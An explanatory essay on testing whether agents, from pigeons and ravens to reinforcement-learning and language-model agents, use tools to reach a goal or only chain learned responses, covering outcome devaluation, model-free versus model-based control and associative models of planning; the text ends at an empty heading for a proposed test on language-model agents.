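# Testing whether AI agents use tools to reach a goal or only chain learned responses

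## What is the difference between using a tool for a goal and chaining learned responses?

In goal-directed tool use, an agent uses an object or program because the agent represents both its goal and how the tool helps achieve it. A chain of learned responses can produce very similar behavior, but the result of each response triggers the next, and nothing in the agent represents the final result. Psychologists first faced the problem of distinguishing the two in animals, and researchers who study artificial agents now face the same problem and have borrowed many of their methods.

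The difference matters when an AI agent's usual method fails. An agent planning towards a goal can adapt its plan to another method, whereas one that only chains learned responses stops when a cue is missing or continues to no purpose. Someone who has watched only successful runs does not know which to expect.

### An agent, a key and a door

An agent might be trained in a grid world, a simulated environment made of squares, where it moves one square at a time. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, which contains a key, and gets a reward only when it reaches a target square in the other. After enough training, it goes straight to the key, picks it up, walks to the door, opens it and walks to the target.

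If this behaviour is a plan, the agent starts from the goal of reaching the target square. It represents the locked door as an obstacle and the key as a way to open it. Holding the key has no value in itself, so the agent would leave the key on the floor if the door were already open.

If the behaviour is a chain of learned responses, seeing the key prompts the agent to approach it and pick it up. Holding the key is the cue for walking to the door, standing at the door with the key is the cue for opening it, and the open door is the cue for walking through to the target. The agent learned each response in training because reward eventually followed. It doesn't need to represent the target while it is picking up the key.

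A recording of the two agents would show the same moves in the same order.

### What counts as a tool

Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition of tool use has had the most influence in research on animals. As reported in St. Amant and Horton's *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, it says that an animal uses a tool when it employs an unattached object outside its body to alter more efficiently the "form, position, or condition" of another object, another organism or itself. The animal must hold or carry the object during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. The key in the grid world counts as a tool under this definition, but the lever that a laboratory rat presses for food does not, because it is fixed to the cage.

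St. Amant and Horton propose a rival definition, in which tool use is control over a freely manipulable external object with the goal of either altering the physical properties of a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction or mediating the flow of information between the user and its surroundings. They added the second goal because of cases such as a gorilla that tested the depth of water with a stick while wading. The gorilla used the stick to get information, without changing the water in any way that mattered.

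Their definition also makes the goal part of tool use. They compare a wasp that pounds a pebble on the ground to flatten the earth around its nest with a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground to crack it and flattens the earth by accident. The physics may be the same in both cases, but only the pebble counts as a tool, because the two animals have different goals. Using this definition here would settle by definition whether an agent's tool use is goal-directed, though it may still be a sensible way to sort animal behaviour. In what follows, a tool is therefore an external object, or for a software agent an external program, that the agent operates to bring about an effect on something else. "To bring about" describes the object's function and leaves open what the agent represents.

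The extension to programs matters for language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text requesting that an external program be run. Neither definition above was written with programs in mind, and a program can't be physically held. However, Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, find a three-part structure in the classical definitions, in which a user acts through a tool on a target. That structure fits tool calls well enough. A call to a program that deletes a file changes its target, as the key changes the door. A call to a search engine is closer to the gorilla's use of the stick, because it gathers information instead of changing the target.

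Tool use alone is weak evidence of planning. Dani and Ramsey point to a 2011 experiment by Teschke and colleagues on woodpecker finches, a species in which only some birds use tools. The experimenters expected the tool users to solve new problems faster because the problems resembled natural tool use. The tool users did no better on the physical tasks than non-users of their own species or a related finch that uses no tools, and they excelled in only one general learning task. Other studies link tool use to higher abilities, so researchers have to establish the connection case by case.

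### Goal-directed actions and response chains

*GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates two criteria for a goal-directed action that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it in some sense wants the outcome. In the key example, an agent that meets both criteria picks up the key because it represents the key as a way through the door to the target, and because it currently values the target.

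An action is goal-directed if the agent chooses it both because it represents that the action leads to an outcome and because it currently wants, or is set to reach, that outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, a review of research on psychiatric disorders, says that goal-directed action combines causal knowledge with the value of the outcome, and that it can fail because either is faulty or because the two are not combined. For example, an agent might have stored the fact that keys open doors and registered that the target is worthless today, but still reach for the key because seeing it triggers the response. "Represent" and "want" need not imply consciousness here. *GOALIATH* separates how a goal shapes behaviour, with or without awareness, from how pursuing the goal feels to the agent, and only the first matters for this distinction.

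A response chain is a series of learned responses in which the result of each response is the cue for the next, so the agent does not need to represent the final outcome. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner introduced the term chaining for the learning of such sequences. Chaining can produce efficient behaviour, so efficiency does not prove that an agent is pursuing a goal. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) proposes a model that learns by chaining and can arrive at optimal behaviour in a wide variety of situations that matter to animals.

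### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, has more exact terms for much the same contrast. A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule, stored or computed, that gives the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s. The two agents in the grid world may have identical policies in the rooms where they trained. They differ in how they choose actions, and *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the two classical ways of doing so.

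*Model-free control* chooses actions by stored values learned from past reward, without predicting what the actions will lead to. For each situation and action the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. After every step it corrects the number. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, the correction is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

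Here s′ is the situation that followed, R(s′) is the reward received there, max Q(s′, a′) is the best stored value available from that situation, γ is the discount for delay and η is the learning rate. Suppose the target gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and picking up the key, opening the door and walking to the target each count as one step. Training then settles on a value of 1 for walking to the target, 0.9 for opening the door and 0.81 for picking up the key. The agent picks up the key because 0.81 is higher than the value of anything else it could do, but that number doesn't show where the reward came from.

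*Model-based control* chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and evaluating those outcomes at the time of choice. The agent searches forward from its current situation, using an internal model of what each action leads to and an estimate of what each situation is worth. In the trained rooms, it also calculates a value of 0.81 for picking up the key, but it does so afresh each time it chooses.

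Suppose the target loses its reward. Once the model-based agent learns this, it changes one entry, the worth of the target, and the value of picking up the key falls to zero at the next calculation. The model-free agent has no such entry to change and must go through the route again. If η is 1 and doing nothing is worth zero, the first trip corrects only the value of the last step, the second corrects the value of opening the door, and the third corrects the value of picking up the key. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* states the general rule that a model-free system cannot adapt its policy to a change until it has directly experienced the long-term consequences of following that policy. The advantage of stored values is that looking them up takes very little computation, while searching through possible futures takes a lot.

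Model-based control nearly meets the belief and desire criteria by construction, and model-free control is a natural way to produce a response chain. The match is not exact, because an agent can also store predictions of which situations tend to follow which and combine them with new values without planning step by step.

### What a test has to change

In the rooms where the agent trained, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. A planning agent fetches the key because the key leads to the target, while a chaining agent fetches it because the key triggers a response it learned in training, where that response led to the target. Even a perfect success rate in those rooms therefore cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run.

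A useful test is therefore an intervention in which the experimenter changes something for which the hypotheses predict different behavior, keeps everything else the same, and watches what the agent does first. *The three principles of action* describes this procedure for a rat that presses a lever for food. The experimenter can make the food less valuable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, or change what the lever does, so that pressing now stops the food. In both cases, the rat keeps pressing if it acts from habit and stops if its pressing is goal-directed.

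There are three things that an experimenter can change, and each has its counterpart in the grid world:

| What changes | Example | If the agent is planning | If the agent is running a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The target square no longer gives a reward | It leaves the key | It fetches the key and opens the door |
| The tool or its effects | The door already stands open | It walks through without the key | It fetches the key first |
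| Which steps are visible or familiar | A screen hides the door | It heads for the door from memory | It stalls, if the sight of the door was its cue |

The agent must be able to find out about the change without first failing at the task. If an experimenter secretly removes the reward, even a planner has no information about the change, so both agents should fetch the key on the next run. The test must also be short, because an agent that chains responses can learn new ones, and after enough trials it will look as flexible as a planner.

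Success and failure on such a test are not equally strong evidence. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's idea that one mechanism is "higher" than another if it makes possible everything the other does and more. An informative experiment tests the animal in a situation where the additional ability should show. If it does not show, that is evidence against the higher mechanism, provided the circumstances were suitable. An agent may also fail because it did not notice that the door was open, or because nothing in its training let it learn what a key does.

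### Planned first steps and habitual later ones

Plans and chains are the ends of a range, and a single run can contain both. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea have merged into one unit, making tea. Once the drinker selects that unit, the steps follow automatically. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) defend this kind of hierarchy, where a goal-directed process selects between single actions and whole habitual sequences. They argue against the alternative, where habit and goal-directed control operate side by side and a separate mechanism decides which of them acts.

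For the agent in the grid world, "fetch the key and open the door" might be one such unit, which the agent selects to reach the target. If the target loses its value before the agent sets off, the agent stays where it is and appears to be planning. If the target loses its value after the agent has picked up the key, the agent may carry on to the door and appear to be running a chain of learned responses. Both observations would be correct, but an experimenter who made the change at only one of these moments would miss the other behavior.

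### Whether association rules out a goal

These tests address an old dispute about whether reasoning from means to ends is anything more than association. Buckner traces the dispute to Aristotle, who held that animals have perception but not reason. Aristotle's commentators therefore had to explain how perception alone could produce animals' flexible behaviour.

On one view, an agent reasons instrumentally when it recognizes that a state it is not yet in and does not value for itself, such as holding a key, would make a difference to reaching a goal, and acts for that reason. A chain of learned responses links situations to responses but not responses to their outcomes, so an agent with only a chain would fetch the key whether or not the target was a goal at the time. Rats press a lever less for a food when they have just eaten plenty of it, so at least some of their behaviour must involve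 more than a chain. On this view, instrumental reasoning does not require language. The agent needs to represent what depends on what in the world, and to act differently when it learns that those connections have changed.

Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, doubt that the two categories are clear enough to be useful. They discuss a 1998 experiment by Akins and Zentall in which untrained quail watched another quail press a lever with its beak or its feet. The observers copied the method they had seen, but only if the other bird had received food for it. They might have inferred that the same action would get them food too, but Papineau and Heyes offer an associative explanation. Quail often feed in company, so the sight of another bird eating may have become a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that rewards behaviour because reward has followed it before. Papineau and Heyes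 suggest a test in which each method produces a different food and the observers have already eaten their fill of one of them. If the birds had only linked the lever to a movement, the meal should not affect which method they copied.

Papineau and Heyes argue that even a positive result would not establish reasoning, since the birds could have learned to associate a response with its outcome, and losing their appetite for that outcome would then suppress the response. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) likewise hold that associative accounts can capture decisions based on beliefs and desires. *What can associative learning do for planning?* reports that simulations of an associative learner reproduced key patterns from planning studies with apes and ravens.

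These arguments count against inferring that an animal does not work by association just because it passed a test. They weaken the distinction between goal-directed actions and response chains much less. An association between a response and its outcome carries information about what the response causes. If that information combines with the outcome's current value to produce the action, the action meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, whatever the underlying mechanism. For the agent with the key, a behavioural test can check whether picking up the key depends on where the key leads and on whether the agent still aims to go there, without settling the dispute about reasoning.

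## How can a chain of learned responses look like a plan?

Chaining can produce new behaviour as well as fixed routines. An animal in an unfamiliar situation may perform separately learned responses one after another and solve a problem on its first attempt. Chaining can also explain why an animal would carry off a tool hours before the tool brings any reward.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

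In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described six chimpanzees trying to get a banana that he had hung too high for them. A small wooden crate stood about 2.5 metres from the spot below the banana. All six jumped for the banana and failed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot, sprang up from it and tore the banana down. Köhler took the pause, the sudden start and the smooth finish as signs of insight.

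Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, set much the same problem to eleven pigeons. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on one object to reach another, so the experimenters could decide which of these skills each bird would have. The full training had three parts:

- The bird learned to push a cardboard box towards a green spot, which moved to a new place along the wall each time. Pushing earned nothing when the spot was absent.
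- With the box fixed in place under a toy banana, the bird learned to climb up and peck the banana.
- The bird spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it.

The birds never saw the banana while they were learning to push the box. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else, and the green spot was gone.

The first three birds with this training behaved very much alike. Each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between banana and box, as if confused. Then it began rather suddenly to push the box towards the banana, looking up and correcting its course on the way. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked, all within about two minutes. Birds with other training did worse, in ways that matched what they lacked:

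| Birds | What they had learned | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three parts | All solved it, three of them quickly and one after 24 minutes, most of them under bright film lights |
| 1 | To push towards the spot, climb and peck, but not to stop jumping and flying | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
| 2 | To climb and peck, and to push without a target | Pushed the box aimlessly, and one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
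| 2 | To climb and peck, but not to push | Never pushed the box |
| 2 | To peck, but not to climb | Stretched towards the banana above the box and soon gave up |

The experiments show that a performance can meet Köhler's criteria for insight and still depend on particular skills the animal had before it faced the problem. Groups of one or two birds are too small to show how reliably each kind of training works.

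### The pigeon's solution, moment by moment

Epstein and colleagues offered a tentative account. At the start, the bird could see both the banana and the box, and each prompted its own responses. The bird's apparent confusion was probably competition between these responses. Stretching for the banana soon faded, because the bird had already learned that an unreachable banana gave no food. It then turned more towards the box, and the sight of the box straight ahead resembled the cue for pushing.

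Once the bird had pushed the box near the banana, it saw a box under a banana, which was the cue for climbing and pecking. The experimenters called this automatic chaining, because the bird's pushing had created the cue for its next response. The bird could stop in the right place without having represented that place beforehand.

*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a harder test that made the competition between learned responses easier to see. Epstein separately taught one pigeon to peck a banana, stand on a box, open a door and push the box towards a target. He then put the box behind the closed door and hung the banana out of reach. The bird reached the banana in just under four minutes, but it kept pecking the door after the door was fully open. When the box was halfway across the chamber, the bird twice climbed onto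 it and stretched for the banana, which was still out of reach. It then pushed the box past the banana and back several times before it climbed up and pecked the banana.

Epstein explains the changes of behaviour partly by resurgence: when a response stops working, responses that worked before in similar circumstances return. His account fits the errors well, since a bird that pecked the door to get at the box would have had little reason to peck it once it was open. However, this was one bird in one test, and an animal with a plan can also make clumsy attempts to carry it out.

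These birds had earned food for pushing a box to a green spot, and Epstein and colleagues could not say for certain why they pushed it to the banana. This is the behaviour that looks most like planning, and the learned-response account explains it least well. The researchers found that birds with no training in pecking the banana did not push the box towards it, but did so once they had learned to peck it. The birds may have generalised from one rewarded target to another, or the tendency to peck towards the banana may have added to the tendency to push. A planning bird would also need to learn that the banana was worth reaching, so the effect of peck training fits both planning and a chain of learned responses.

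### A second box that is no use

In *"Insight" in pigeons*, Cook and Fowler (2013) repeated the original experiment with two new pigeons, then tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. If they did, they should have preferred a box they could stand on to one they could not.

The repeat showed that success can depend on details of training. One bird pushed the box around for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, and never climbed. In its training, food had come the moment the box touched the target, so it may simply have learned to push until food arrived. The experimenters stopped rewarding pushes when the target was absent, and they waited two seconds after the box reached the target before giving food. After six sessions of the revised training, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The second bird had the revised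 training before its first test and solved the problem in 166 seconds.

For the main test, one bird from the first experiment and one newcomer learned to push two blue boxes to the target. One box had a flat top. The other had a funnel and blunt metal points sticking up from it, so it was nearly impossible to stand on. Each bird pushed the two boxes equally well in training and practised standing on other boxes. Then the experimenters put both blue boxes in the arena with the banana out of reach.

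The experienced bird shuttled between the two boxes in both of its tests and never reached the banana. In the first test, it moved the useless box 138 centimetres and the usable one 108. The newcomer reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but in the second test it moved the useless box much further than the usable one. With only the flat box present, it reached the banana in 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart by sight, since it quickly learned to push only the useless one when only pushing that box earned food.

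Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds were not working from means to ends. On their chaining account, a single box leads smoothly from one response to the next, but two boxes with the same history of reward compete, and the sequence breaks up. The sample was tiny, and a third pigeon did very little in its tests. Nobody checked whether that bird could solve the problem with one box.

The argument also has a gap, because neither bird had practised standing on the blue boxes. A bird might have planned its actions without knowing that the box with the funnel was useless. That would explain why a bird chose the wrong box, but it explains the aimless movement less well. A planner that believed both boxes would work could have taken either one straight to the banana. The experienced bird had done this when there was one box but failed to do it when there were two.

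### How value moves back along a chain

In these experiments the birds had earned food for every part of the solution during training. Saving a tool is harder to explain, because picking it up brings no food at the time. However, a conditioned reinforcer can strengthen a response that brings no immediate food. For example, when a trainer has often sounded a click before giving food, the animal will learn a new response that produces only the click.

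The biologist Johan Lind used this principle in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, with a model that he had earlier developed with Enquist and Ghirlanda. The model keeps two kinds of stored value. One, v, is the value of making a particular response to a particular stimulus. The other, w, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. There is also u, the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone. After each response, two corrections follow:

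v ← v + α (u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ and w′ are the inborn and learned values of the stimulus that the response led to, and α is the learning rate. The first line moves the value of the response towards the sum of u′ and w′. The second does the same for the value of the stimulus that the animal was responding to, which is how a stimulus becomes a conditioned reinforcer in the model.

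Suppose an animal sees a tool, takes it, arrives at a feeding apparatus, uses the tool there and gets food worth 8. All learned values start at zero, responses cost nothing and both learning rates are one half. Over three trials, the values of the two responses are:

| After trial | Using the tool | Taking the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |

On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that has no value yet, so the value of taking the tool stays at 0. Using the tool leads to food, so the value of using it rises by half of 8, to 4. The second line of the model also gives the apparatus a learned value of 4.

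On the second trial, taking the tool leads to the apparatus, which has a value of 4, so the value of taking the tool rises by half of 4, to 2. The values of using the tool and of the apparatus both rise from 4 to 6. On the third trial, the value of taking the tool rises halfway from 2 to 6, to 4. With more trials, the values of both responses approach 8, although food never directly follows taking the tool. Without w, the value of taking the tool would stay at 0 however long training lasted.

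In the model, the animal is more likely to choose responses with higher values, but there is some room for exploration. Suppose the animal must choose between the tool and a snack it can eat at once, and that taking the snack has a value of 2. If these are the only options and the exploration parameter is 1, as in Lind's simulations, the animal takes the tool 12% of the time with the values from trial 1, 50% with those from trial 2 and 88% with those from trial 3. An observer would see an animal learning to pass up a small reward for a larger one later.

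Enquist and colleagues show that this holds beyond short examples. Under suitable conditions and with enough experience, the learned value of each situation comes close to the total reward that can be expected to follow it. An agent with complete knowledge of its environment could calculate these totals by dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the best sequence of actions.

Learning a chain of responses takes a lot of experience because, in the model, an animal must reach the reward by chance before any value can pass back to earlier steps. Enquist and colleagues estimate that an animal needs at least 10,000 attempts to learn a four-step task with ten possible responses at each step, if any mistake sends it back to the start. Trainers avoid this by teaching the last step first and then adding earlier ones, so the learning time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.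 Pretraining helps animals in a similar way in experiments on tool use.

Lind also cites programs that have beaten human masters at Go and chess as evidence of the power of associative learning. These programs are poor examples of chaining because they combine learned values with a search through possible future moves. The programs he cites that learned to play video games are better examples.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

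Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans, five of each according to Scientific American. The apes first learned to use a particular tool to get food from an apparatus. In the test, they could see suitable and unsuitable tools but could not reach the apparatus. They then had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools left behind. An hour later the apes could return and use the apparatus if they had taken the right tool and brought it back. They brought back the right tool more often than a baseline measure predicted, and another experiment extended the delay to 14 hours. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the precursors of human planning evolved in great apes more than 14 million years ago.

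Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, made a similar claim about five ravens. The birds learned to open a food apparatus with a stone and to trade a token (a bottle cap) to a person for food. Later they had to choose the stone or token from among useless objects 15 minutes before they could use it. They chose and used the stone in an average of 11 of 14 trials, and chose the token 143 times out of 144. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of stone trials and 96% of token trials.

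Next, the experimenters added a small piece of food to the tray. A bird could eat it at once if it gave up the other objects. The ravens still took the stone in about 74% of trials and the token in about 73%. When neither was available, they always took the food.

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two main arguments against simpler explanations. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials, counting the two tasks separately, so they could not have formed the habit during the test. The ravens also took the delay into account: when they could use the object straight away, they chose it over the small piece of food every time. If the object had become valuable in itself, the delay should have made no difference.

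### How well the model fits

Lind ran the training and tests of both studies through his model, with 500 simulated animals. The simulated animals chose the useful objects more often than the useless ones, as the real animals did. The model also reproduced the ravens' better performance. In the model, this advantage came from the ravens' longer pretraining and from a session in which they learned that the useless objects gave no food. When Lind removed w, the simulated animals did not learn to choose the tools and came to prefer the small reward.

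The simulations weaken both apparent signs that the ravens planned. By the first test trial, the birds had exchanged the token for a reward 35 times and used the stone successfully several times, so they could already have learned to value both objects. That earlier learning could explain their success on the first trial, although learning during the test could not.

The model also reproduced the effect of delay. Without a delay, the useful object led to food immediately and on every choice, whereas in the delayed trials, according to Lind, only every second choice could lead to food. The birds also did the experiment without a delay last, after many more rewarded trials. A difference in performance between delays therefore doesn't show that a raven represents how far away a future event is.

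The simulated ravens did not fully match the real ones. The real ravens did better with the stone, which Lind attributes to their long experience with people and objects. Their rate of choosing tokens also fell more sharply when the small reward appeared.

The model fit worst on an experiment that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning. New apes received food if they brought the right tool back, but did not have to use it. If the earlier apes had merely learned that carrying a tool led to food, the new apes should have learned this too. They returned with the right tool only 2 times in 16, fewer than the model predicted. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would bring the model closer to the result, and that the link between tool and food may have been hard to learn. Both are possible, but he proposed them after seeing the result. Some apes also never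 attempted the problem, which makes the number hard to interpret either way.

The simulations show that chaining can produce most of the pattern, but not that the animals were chaining. Lind had to guess some of the inputs, including how much the ravens valued the two foods, and he compared the model with average scores from a few phases of each study. He did not test a planning model against the same scores. He appropriately concludes only that association cannot be ruled out.

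### What defenders of animal planning reply

Some of the evidence against association predates Lind's paper. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) point to a study by Dufour and Sterck of chimpanzees extensively trained to exchange an object for food. The chimpanzees failed to collect the object when the exchange came an hour after the choice. If apes simply picked up whatever had earned them the most food, these chimpanzees should have collected it.

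This is a fair objection to the simplest associative account. It is also a problem for Lind's model, in which a well-trained object stays valuable, although he did not simulate that study. But it is odd evidence for planning, since a chimpanzee that planned for the exchange would also have taken the object. Osvath and Persson found that other chimpanzees and orangutans could manage the delayed exchange after 5 to 14 initial training trials. They also cite an earlier experiment, which tested whether apes treated a tool as merely a rewarded object, as evidence that association alone could not explain the apes' choices.

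Other defenders cite evidence from different tasks. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose different tools depending on which apparatus they had seen being set up, so they had no fixed preference for one tool. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, cites chicks that can find their way around a barrier with no previous experience of such problems. This counts against a learned chain, but an inborn tendency could produce the behavior without a plan. The same review describes planning in ravens as an open debate. Hampton (2019) argues more firmly in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the raven experiments do not demonstrate planning and that researchers need to test other explanations directly.

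Part of this dispute is about what "planning" means. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently sense, in areas where it has no natural predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, and his university announced the work under the title *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*. He says the model can generate goal-directed behaviour, because it forms expectations about the value of future states and tends to choose what leads to more value, but that it cannot mentally simulate different outcomes.

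The model does not meet the stricter definition of goal-directed action used here, because its stored values, like those in Q-learning, do not record which reward they came from. Lind acknowledges that the model has no motivational states such as hunger, so a simulated raven that had just eaten its fill would choose the stone as readily as a hungry one. He recommends giving no rewards during the test in future studies, as experimenters do when they check whether an animal still works for a food it no longer wants.

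## What does it show when the goal is changed?

In outcome devaluation, the standard way to change an animal's goal, the experimenter makes a reward worthless after training and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test in the early 1980s with rats that pressed a lever for food.

The test lets an experimenter check the belief and desire criteria. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that devaluing the food should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and can use the food's current value to decide whether to press.

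### Train, devalue, test

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a typical procedure. The experimenters first trained rats to press a lever for a reward. Then, on each of three days, they gave every rat 40 rewards without requiring it to press. Immediately afterwards, they injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and a comparison group with salt water. A day after the last session, each rat had ten minutes with the lever, during which pressing produced nothing.

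The food has to be devalued separately from the action. If a rat pressed a lever, ate and then felt sick, ordinary learning would lower the stored value of pressing because pressing had led to a bad result. If the rat instead gets sick after eating food it was given freely, the devaluation can reduce pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces that food.

The test has to run without food for a similar reason. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much as the comparison rats when pressing produced no pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets would have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

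The comparison group is necessary because any rat presses less when pressing stops paying. What counts is the difference between the groups.

Finally, the experimenter has to check that the food really lost its value. In the amphetamine study, this check was a further session in which the rats could earn the reward again. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats which had learned to avoid a food in their home cage also ate less of it in the test box, yet pressed the lever as often as before. The lever slid into the box as a conspicuous cue, and the sudden appearance of a tool might trigger a response from an AI agent in the same way.

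### A worthless outcome at the end of a tool chain

The same procedure works for a chain that includes a tool. Suppose an animal has learned to take a tool to a feeding apparatus and use it there to get food worth 8. After long training, the stored values of taking the tool and using it are both close to 8, as in Lind's model. The experimenter lets the animal eat its fill of that food in another room, then offers it the tool.

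A planning animal can tell that the tool leads to food it doesn't want, so it leaves the tool on the first trial. An animal with only stored values has not yet had an experience that would change them. With no food in the test and a learning rate of one half, the value of taking the tool is still 8 at the first two choices. It falls to 6 at the third choice and 4 at the fourth, as the low value of the last step spreads back to the earlier one. The values are the same for an animal that is still hungry, so stored values alone predict no difference between the two groups.

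A full animal might also do less of everything. The experimenter can rule this out with two tools that lead to different foods, only one of which the animal has eaten. A planner should then stop using the tool that leads to the food it has eaten and keep using the other. A lethargic animal would neglect both tools, and an animal relying on stored values would keep using both.

Passing this test does not prove that the animal plans step by step. An agent could also drop the right tool immediately by using a successor representation, which is a stored prediction of which situations tend to follow the present one.

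### The effect of long training

After moderate training, rats press a lever less when its food reward is devalued. After extensive training they keep pressing, which psychologists take as the sign of a habit. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link from the situation to the response until that link controls the behaviour. If this is right, an agent could pass a devaluation test early in training and fail it later.

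Long training does not always have this effect, even in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just had access to alcohol pressed less on the lever that produced it, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Over that time, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

The effect has been very hard to produce in people. In the first of five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on one side of a screen signalled a shock to the wrist on that side, which the student could prevent by pressing the matching foot pedal in time. One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students so, and ran nine trials without any shocks. Students who had practised more were no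 more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

The second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, and the third used a task in which experimenters tell participants that some rewards no longer count. The last two were attempts to repeat the one published demonstration of the effect in people. In that study, participants learned to press keys for snacks and then ate their fill of one. Those who had trained over three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues found no increase in habits with training in any of the five experiments.

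Two other groups later failed to repeat the snack result. Many of their participants kept responding for the devalued snack after only one day, so the groups concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks they earned during the test, so they might have wanted them for later. They might also not have been full.

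To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and, after training, made one outcome cost the participant money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like responding than one day, and most students in both groups behaved in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for students who kept responding, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. Data from the two earlier studies showed the same link between continued responding and less effective devaluation. The analyses of misunderstanding and of the older data were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

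The other standard test in this field changes the link between response and reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that it did no better at revealing habits in people, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

These studies make persistence hard to interpret. An agent that still fetches the key after the target has lost its reward may be running a chain of learned responses, or it may still value the target or have forgotten which key leads there. Anyone testing an artificial agent therefore needs to check separately that the agent has registered the new value and that it can still report or otherwise show what each action leads to.

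### Simulated agents with a default policy

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built simulated agents in which a habit-like process develops beside a more flexible one. Each agent has two neural networks that receive the same inputs. One produces a control policy, π, which determines what the agent does. The other produces a default policy, π₀, which has to stay simple. Training maximises

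E[R] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it, and λ sets how much these two costs matter. The agent does best when the default policy captures its most common behaviour in a simple form and the control policy departs from it only when that earns enough extra reward.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two locations was the goal, and one location was the goal more often. The trained agent reached either goal when cued. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent went to the more common goal regardless of the cue. The default network had learned to ignore the cue because it added little to the network's prediction of what the agent would usually do. Tests using only the common goal would not have revealed this deficit.

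Moskovitz and colleagues also reproduced the effect of long training. They rewarded an agent for an action for a shorter or longer time, then gave the reward whether or not the agent took the action. The longer the agent had trained, the longer it took to stop. During training, the default policy came to favour the rewarded action, and the penalty for departing from that policy made the control policy slower to change. Removing the default network weakened the effect. This was not a devaluation test, because the outcome kept its value, but it shows how an artificial agent could become less flexible with practice. Whether other agents behave this way depends on whether anything in their training works like the default policy.

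### A proposed devaluation test for language-model agents

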